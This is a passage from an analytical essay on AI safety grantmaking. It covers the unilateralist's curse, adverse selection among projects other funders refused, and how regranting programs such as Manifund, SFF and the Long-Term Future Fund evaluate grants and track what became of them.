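The calculation above depends on how much damage a bad project can do. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg studied what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone (*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

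In their model, each person estimates the action's true value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish or biased towards acting. But the most optimistic person decides what happens, and that person is likely to overestimate by more in a larger group. The same thing happens at auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

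Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 40 it is 99.9%. Even if the true value is −2, somebody in a group of 40 will go ahead 60% of the time.

The arithmetic is the same for a project that merely fails, but then the donor loses only the grant and can give that regrantor less money next year. A harmful project can do far more damage than the loss of the grant, and most of the people it hurts had no say. A grantee might lobby so aggressively that politicians stop listening to other AI safety groups, or publish something that helps people build dangerous systems. Even if 39 people see the danger, the project can go ahead if the fortieth funds it. Stefan Schubert raised this concern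 about spreading decisions among more funders in a comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), but added that funders can reduce the risk by talking to each other.

One of Manifund's founders, commenting on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), used two imaginary sets of 100 projects to show how much the value of screening depends on the size of the harm. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Funding everything gives +600. Screening out the four harmful projects would add 400, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of also losing the big success is below 40%. In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything gives −1,000. A funder would do better to screen out the harmful projects even if that meant losing both successes.

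The founder thought real projects looked more like the first set. This seems right for stipends, travel and most technical research, but is less obvious for advocacy or work with dangerous information.

A broader objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that history may not support their advice to defer to the group, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought those societies closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about history against them.

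That last point may apply to AI safety funding, where one large foundation provides most of the money. If that foundation is too cautious about unusual projects, a few dozen people with small budgets probably correct more mistakes than they cause. This is a reason to fund more unusual projects, but not a reason to fund one that several informed people think is dangerous.

### Ways to stop a harmful grant

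The simplest remedy is to ask other people before paying. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders dropped several projects after colleagues argued that the projects would do harm. Asking takes time, but a regrantor can limit it to the few grants that could do serious damage.

Someone who can't ask others can be stricter instead. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stricter in a version of their model where actions are as likely to be good as bad. When two people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. They also suggest imagining a vote among everyone who could act, and going ahead only if the majority would probably agree. Applying that rule to every grant would defeat the purpose of regranting, because unusual projects would lose the vote, so it makes more sense to use it only for projects that might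 do harm.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic person then decides. If each of SFF's 12 recommenders had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, at least one would block it 72% of the time. If it took three objections to block a project, the good project would be blocked only 11% of the time, while a project that each recommender had a 50% chance of opposing would be blocked 98% of the time.

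SFF's managers can also overrule individuals. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, Habryka said SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, including about 25 that had expected to get money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. A ban on a whole category stops dangerous projects without anyone having to identify them, but it also stops good ones. These groups had been counting on speculation grants because the main round is so slow. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time, and he said the decision finally persuaded him to build it.

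Small grants limit how much money a regrantor can waste, but they don't limit harm, because publishing a dangerous idea takes almost no money. Legal checks like Manifund's can also miss bad projects, since a project can be legal and have a charitable purpose but still be a terrible idea. Public reasons for a grant help only if outsiders see them before the money is spent, and publicity is what makes some projects risky.

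Refusing money may not stop a risky project, because the applicant can go to the next funder. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* includes a draft rejection letter for this situation, with a plain statement that the project may be too risky and an offer of a call with an expert who can explain why. Most funders would dislike sending it, but it might save several others from having to spot the same danger.

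### Projects that another funder has refused

Someone who can approve grants alone will often consider projects that others have already turned down. Projects still looking for money are worse, on average, than those already funded, an effect economists call adverse selection.

Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described some real refusals in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, changing details to protect the applicants. One academic proposed research in a subfield that none of the managers knew. It sounded promising until a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the supposedly new idea was a common line of work. Another applicant had already received a grant, produced nothing and never explained why. Many of the refused projects later got money from someone else.

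Several donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the fund would approve it and they could provide the money faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects. A donor who relies on a slower funder's expected approval needs to check whether that funder has already rejected the project.

How much weight other funders should give a refusal depends on the reason for it. Suppose half of all projects are good, and a large funder refuses 30% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Only 27% of the projects it refuses are good. Suppose instead that the funder turns away half of all applicants without judging their merit, because they want too little money or would cause legal trouble, and judges the rest as before. Then 42% of the projects it refuses are good. If it never considers merit, other funders can learn nothing about merit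 from its refusals.

Some refusals have little to do with merit. According to Manifund, Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, so it would probably turn down a researcher who wants $20,000 however good the project is. Manifund gave a budget to Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview, partly so that he could fund things Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Habryka claimed that Longview's need for grants that look credible often rules out 99% of the possible impact. He couldn't have measured that, but a large foundation does have more reason than an individual to avoid embarrassing its donors.

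This defence is weaker for projects that the Long-Term Future Fund refused. The fund specialised in small, odd grants, and Zhang wrote that it mostly rejected projects because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost. Concerns about reputation also vary in how much they bear on a project's value. A funder may avoid an applicant because the press would mock the project, which is weak evidence against it, or because former colleagues say the applicant fakes data, which is a strong reason to doubt the work.

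Stein-Perlman thinks that asking the other grantmakers what they know is often an easy solution. They can't always answer. Zhang explained that some of the fund's information was private, that writing up refusals took time, and that other funders might copy its decisions. Because funders might copy each other, it is better to ask for facts than for a verdict. It is useful to hear from another funder that an applicant never delivered on an earlier grant, but a bare "we said no" might only mean that the managers were busy.

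A grantmaker can also be too cautious. Zhang had minor worries about one applicant and was still looking into them when another grantmaker funded the project. As far as Zhang could tell, that grantmaker hadn't done the same checks, but none of the worries came true.

### Who gets a careful reading

Insiders have an advantage because approvers don't have time to investigate strangers. Mowshowitz admits that this happened in SFF's 2024 round. He read most applications once, looked at some of the links and moved on. Even the applicants he talked to mostly got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He apologised to outsiders whose excellent projects he might have supported given more time, but he still told outsiders to apply because the possible grant is so large compared with the effort.

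In the approval model, this advantage can matter more than project quality. The bad project has an 87% chance of getting money if all 40 speculators look at it because they know the applicant, while the unusual good project has a 27% chance if only three look at it because its applicant is a stranger.

Open applications let strangers apply, but they don't require speculators to read far enough down the list to reach them. Asking ten randomly chosen speculators to read each application would give every unusual good project the same 65% chance of approval, whoever sent it.

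Changing the evaluators gives rejected applicants a new chance. If 12 recommenders each have a 10% chance of championing the unusual project, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. If the same 12 people return next year and haven't changed their minds, a second application achieves nothing. With 12 new people, the chance over the two rounds rises to 92%, or to 85% if only half are new. SFF replaces some of its recommenders each year. But bad projects also get another chance, and new recommenders from the same social circle may know no more outsiders than the old ones did.

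### ACX Grants: one decider, 654 applications

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants program open to anyone. He chooses the winners with advice from experts. The program covers all kinds of charitable and scientific projects, only a few of them about AI safety. The 2025 application took 15 to 30 minutes to fill in. Alexander had about $200,000 of his own to give, and readers and other donors added more.

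According to Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the program received 654 applications and funded 42, or 6.4%. The grants he listed total about $1.6 million and average $42,000, almost the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

After the first round, Alexander compared himself in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* to a medical student who has passed every exam, then meets a real patient and realises he knows nothing. By 2025, volunteer experts in each field reviewed a shortlist and helped him settle the final list. About 100 more people offered to help, but he didn't call on them because no application clearly matched their expertise. An enthusiastic expert can rescue an odd project, as a champion can at SFF, but only by convincing Alexander to fund it.

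The low acceptance rate doesn't show that a single decider has higher standards, because Alexander would have funded more projects with more money. He told the rejected applicants that many of their ideas were great. He turned some down because he couldn't investigate them well enough to feel comfortable, and others because he had a conflict of interest or had run out of money. Other funders should therefore hold a rejection from ACX Grants against an applicant only slightly.

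His figures also show that independence is an unrealistic assumption. If 40 people were each as strict as Alexander and chose independently, 93% of the applications would be accepted by at least one of them. Real experts would agree that many of the 654 were hopeless, and would compete to fund many of the same good ones.

Alexander's advisers had an insider advantage too, since two of the 42 grants, each for $50,000, went to projects run by his evaluators. He disclosed this and brought in an outside funder to help pay for both. Some of the advisers also judge applications elsewhere. Habryka, who advised on the AI applications, is a speculator at SFF and runs Lightcone Commons, so an AI safety researcher could apply to all three and have him read each application.

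## What became of the grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere, a researcher who later became a Manifund regrantor, checked what recipients in two of the fund's early rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, had done with the money. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then judged whether the project had achieved what the fund hoped for. He deliberately kept the searches short, and he left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

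| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 projects, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere couldn't judge six others, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. At first he took the lack of any online trace as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find.

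Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He was partly disappointed, though he thought the rate might be right for a fund that takes big risks. One reader worried instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table leaves out how large each success was, so it can't show whether the rate was too low or too high. A project that achieved more than the other 22 combined would still count as only one of the six that beat expectations.

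Grantees who had already done similar work did much better than the rest. The fund could probably have raised its success rate by requiring such experience, but it would have missed people who can't afford to gain it through unpaid work.

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund also unexpectedly received about $715,000 after applications for that round had closed, and the managers reopened them for two weeks. The round paid out $875,150. Most of the grants that Sempere reviewed came from that round, so they may include projects that the fund wouldn't have supported in an ordinary year.

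By 2022 the fund was making many more grants under a different chair, Asya Bergal. She wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she had no particular reason to think the grants' quality had declined. This was her impression of a fund she ran, and she gave no count of results like Sempere's.

### Judging the process instead

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended the fund because it had strong applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and could use much more money. Giving What We Can also knew of no clearly better option. It criticized the managers for recording too little of their reasoning and taking too long to reply, problems it mostly blamed on applications growing faster than the fund's capacity.

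A fund could meet all of these conditions and still have achieved little. The evaluators had good reasons for looking at process, since results in this field take years to appear and experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm. They also had an average of only about 10 researcher-days for each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

Giving What We Can compared the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund run by Longview, which advises large donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview made fewer, larger grants, spent more time on each and needed fewer improvements to its process, but that a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for something nobody else would fund. Townsend couldn't tell which fund did more good with an extra dollar, so Giving What We Can recommended both and split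 the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

He also disclosed that Giving What We Can had started Longview's fund and written its public reports. Both organisations belonged to Effective Ventures, which also housed the Long-Term Future Fund, so the assessment was not fully independent.

Townsend checked one older Longview grant against its results. Longview had written down forecasts when it made the grant, and the grantee had met or beaten them. Any funder could record and check forecasts with little effort. By 2023, however, Longview was checking its forecasts only when it renewed a grant, so it was less likely to learn from grantees it had stopped supporting.

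Both recommended funds are now closing. For 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it promises the results of that evaluation by December and a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to let Giving What We Can evaluate the Transformative AI Fund then.

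The two closing funds will still distribute donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026. Some later donations may go to the nuclear fund, but the rest will wait for the 2027 evaluations. If none of the candidates passes, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose grants themselves. Donors who want independent evidence before giving to an AI safety fund therefore have to wait.

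### Manifund's favourites and poor fits

For its 2026 fundraising, Manifund asked an AI model, Claude, to rank all its past regrants by how well they had turned out. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* presented six of the top eight as success stories. Those six regrants totalled about $740,000, roughly 15% of the $5.1 million Manifund lists for all its regrants. A ranking like this also favours projects that left plenty of evidence online.

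A year earlier, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, new staff member Richardson had picked three regrants that Manifund was proud of and three that had been poor fits for the program. Regrantors had given about $190,000 to the first three and $550,000 to the other three, which is more than a sixth of everything they gave before the 2025 cycle.

The first poor fit was a $200,000 grant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a new test of AI models. The proposal was confidential, so other donors couldn't judge it, and Epoch already had a lot of money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson also feared that AI companies would use such tests to train more capable models, in which case the grant may have done harm even if the test was excellent.

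Another $250,000 went from Dan Hendrycks to an online magazine started by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson liked the magazine but thought donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own projects could give to the center directly. Hendrycks objected that the magazine was only a couple of weeks old and that his grant for the test of dangerous knowledge would have been a better example.

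The third was a $100,000 grant from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson thought was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave stood by the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few such groups to have gained any traction in the European Union and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

None of these grants had clearly failed. Manifund's main complaint was that most of the money went to established organisations that didn't need a regrantor to discover them. By that standard, SaferAI looks like a better fit than the other two, because the largest funder couldn't support it.

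Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research, one of the favourites, was also partly a disappointment. It received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the 2023 edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, who had paid for part of it, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a good grant.

### Six early grants

Success stories chosen by funders should be compared with lists of grants compiled for other reasons. Sempere published two of his evaluations, one of a well-known YouTuber and one of a community organiser in Moscow. Joel Becker listed all eight of his 2023 regrants in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. Two of them, to ChinaTalk and Rob Long, later appeared among Manifund's success stories. The table adds Timaeus, Manifund's favourite, and Ought, which the Long-Term Future Fund said at the time had little need for more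 money.

| Project | Early grant | Other money at the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 (Manifund, 2023) | None yet for its research | Merged with Resolution, which raised $160 million |
| ChinaTalk | About $37,000 (Manifund, 2023–24) | Subscriptions | Five full-time staff and several large funders |
| Rob Long | $7,200 (Manifund, 2023) | None for this work | Founded Eleos AI, which raised over $2 million |
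| Robert Miles | $39,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–19) | About $12,000 a year from supporters | Another $121,575 from the same fund in 2023 |
| Kocherga | $50,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–19) | Too little to stay open, by its organiser's account | Survived and moved online |
| Ought | $50,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) | Two main funders | $5 million through FTX regranting |

Manifund's regrantors gave **Timaeus** its first research money, and other funders soon followed. The regrants made up a little under a quarter of the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave it $500,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* reproduces an entry for $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder, said that the regrants let the team start months earlier and that he was "pretty sure" they helped with later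 fundraising.

Manifund puts a much higher value on those early grants, claiming that this one project repaid its whole regranting budget. Resolution is a new AI safety organisation that merged with Timaeus and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. Manifund then assumed that each year's donations buy the same share of a charity's impact, which makes the original $143,000 worth $7.6 million.

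Manifund called the 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus. The regrants would be worth as much as the $5.2 million regranting budget if Timaeus got about 14% of the credit, but only $1.9 million if it got 5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* lists the $160 million before the merger when it describes Resolution's first months. If the money came first, Coefficient may have been paying mainly for the team members who weren't from Timaeus.

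The calculation also gives a high return to grants that mattered less, although an early donor deserves credit only for the growth its money caused. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on its regrants to Apollo Research, which raised perhaps $20 million in 2026, but Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders when the regrantors gave.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, is a smaller success but in some ways better evidence for regranting. It ran on about $35,000 a year, and Manifund provided its first outside funding. Becker thought philanthropists avoided it because they lacked expertise on China and feared the politics. By the time he looked back on his eight grants, most of the others had attracted significant money from elsewhere, but ChinaTalk hadn't.

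Coefficient and other large funders eventually supported ChinaTalk. Until then, the regrants let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. ChinaTalk reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before the company surprised most Western observers in January 2025. ChinaTalk had 26,000 subscribers before the first regrant, so it would probably have survived without one, but with less coverage during those two years.

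Rob Long wouldn't have asked for money without Becker's prompting, but he might still have founded Eleos a year later. Eleos later evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Manifund describes as the first officially commissioned evaluation of its kind. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", though grantees have an obvious reason to praise their funders.

**Robert Miles** makes videos about AI safety, which averaged about 20,000 views before the grant. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view if the fund paid once a year, and thought it would still be cheap at several times that price. But Miles already had an audience and some income from supporters, so the grant didn't cause all of the growth. Sempere also couldn't tell how many viewers became researchers or donors. Four years later the same fund was still paying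 him a year's salary, which shows that small funders don't always hand successful projects on to larger ones.

**Kocherga** was a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. If Matyuhin is right, a delay in the grant would have closed Kocherga. By 2021 it was holding 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but he doesn't read Russian and found the case for Kocherga's impact much the same as three years before.

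By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants to **Ought**, which wanted to apply ideas from AI alignment to practical tools, can't be credited with much of its later financial success. The fund supported Ought in two successive rounds and said that hiring limited it more than money did. In the second round, the fund also wanted to make Ought less dependent on its two main funders. Ought has since become rich enough to sponsor a fund on Lightcone Commons.

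Becker's other six regrants are just as relevant, though a list of successes would leave them out. They totaled about $26,000 and included money for a campaign to pause frontier AI, a project linking neuroscience with interpretability, and a forecasting website whose creator hadn't yet claimed his $2,500. Becker still stood by most of his choices but didn't describe what these projects had achieved. If Long and ChinaTalk are real successes, two out of eight is an excellent record for a $51,000 portfolio, even if the other six achieved nothing.

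### Why the failures are hard to find

The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. It sees its role as making recommendations and leaves any reporting to the organisations that pay the grants. Some of those organisations may collect useful reports, but later recommenders won't necessarily see them. This is a serious gap for a fund that recommended $63.1 million in its 2026 main round.

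When someone has evaluated the grants, the failures have usually stayed private. Sempere withheld most of his evaluations because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken a sensible risk and failed, and because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone badly. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked for no public report on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. Manifund publishes every regrant on its website, but readers may not learn how the project turned out. In a 2023 review of another of its programs, which let investors fund charitable projects in return for a share of later prizes, Manifund found that updates had been infrequent.

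Even complete reports on a small group of grants would be a poor guide to the average grant's value. Suppose one grant in 50 produces something worth $5 million and the rest produce nothing, so the average grant is worth $100,000. A review of 23 grants has a 63% chance of finding no successes, which would put the average at zero. Finding exactly one would put it at about $217,000. The estimate can't come close to $100,000, however carefully the reviewer investigates each grant.

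Later funding is easier to count than results, but the later funders are often connected to the earlier ones. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus, had mentored Hoogland. Hubinger and Gleave were both managers of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2021, *July 2021*), before they became Manifund regrantors. The fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the same report. One donor's money can therefore reach a project through more than one of the funders named on its website.

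### What speculation grant settlements would measure

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund settles a speculation grant, it uses the recommenders' valuations to decide how much goes back into the speculator's budget. If it published these valuations, donors could see only which speculators chose projects that the recommenders also liked.

The settlements still wouldn't show whether either the speculators or the recommenders were right. Suppose half of 100 projects have a famous founder, and both groups prefer those projects. Grants to famous founders would settle well and the others badly, even if 20% of the projects in each half succeeded. The settlements would then accurately measure how much the two groups agree, but not the quality of the projects.

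The values would be more useful if someone compared them with results a few years later. The reviewers shouldn't know how each grant had settled, or they might favour the ones that did well. Speculation grants suit this check because applicants keep the money even if the round rejects them. Probably about 30 applicants were rejected but kept their grants in 2025, and their results would show whether the recommenders had overlooked anything good. Comparing them directly with the successful applicants would be unfair, though, because the successful ones received nearly $400,000 on average.

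### Following the applicants who just missed out

Finding out whether a fund's money made a difference requires following people who didn't get it, ideally applicants who were narrowly rejected. An applicant who scored slightly below the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold probably had much the same prospects as one who scored slightly above it, so a large difference in what the two did next would probably be due to the grant.

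From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants and accepted half of the applications that managers didn't reject at first sight. That implies managers seriously considered and turned down roughly 330 applications. Two years later, a researcher could contact 40 people from each side of the funding threshold and ask them all whether the project went ahead, who paid for it, how long it was delayed, and whether they still work on AI safety.

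Suppose 32 of the 40 funded projects went ahead, and so did 20 of the 40 rejected ones. The grants would then have caused about 12 projects to happen. At the fund's average of $43,000 per grant, the 40 grants would have cost $1.72 million, or about $143,000 for each additional project. The other 20 funded projects would have happened without the grants, although some might have started later or used another funder's money. If rejected applicants went ahead as often and as soon as funded ones, the fund's money mainly replaced somebody else's.

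The managers' scoring could bias this comparison. A manager who badly wanted to fund a project could give it an extra half point, so the projects just above the threshold might have been better to begin with. An unusual number of scores just above the threshold, and few just below it, would suggest this had happened. The researcher should also check whether applicants in the two groups had similar experience when they applied.

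Changes in the fund's finances offer a way around this problem. An application that scored 2.3 would have passed in October 2022 but failed in December, after the threshold had risen. Managers scoring applications in October couldn't have adjusted their scores to the later threshold. But FTX collapsed at the same time, so applicants rejected in December had fewer other sources of funding, and the comparison would overstate how much a grant matters when money is plentiful.

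Another change would help to measure the effects of waiting. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports that the fund's managers put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above their funding bar on hold because they didn't know how much money they would have. Comparing the best of these with the weakest grants that the fund paid immediately would show how many people gave up, found other money or started late. One applicant who commented on the report had heard nothing for four months, and anyone who had dropped a project by then would be especially useful to study.

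Groups of 40 are large enough to detect a difference if 80% of projects go ahead in one group and 50% in the other. But a study would need nearly 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that grants raise the rate of major successes from 2% to 5%, and the Long-Term Future Fund made only about 820 grants in nine years. The comparison could therefore show whether grants near the threshold led to more work, but probably not whether they led to more major successes like Timaeus.

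As a new fund, the Transformative AI Fund could plan ahead by asking applicants on its form for permission to contact them in two years, whether or not they receive a grant. When it has more borderline projects than money, it could choose among them by lottery, so that only chance determined which were funded. It could then publish overall results for the funded and unfunded groups, without making any individual's failure public.

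A study that contacted 80 people would cost little compared with the grants. After Sempere's review, the head of EA Funds at the time suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation of the funds that readers rated highly enough, whatever it found. Contacting 80 people would take more work, but even at $50,000 the study would cost about as much as one typical grant.
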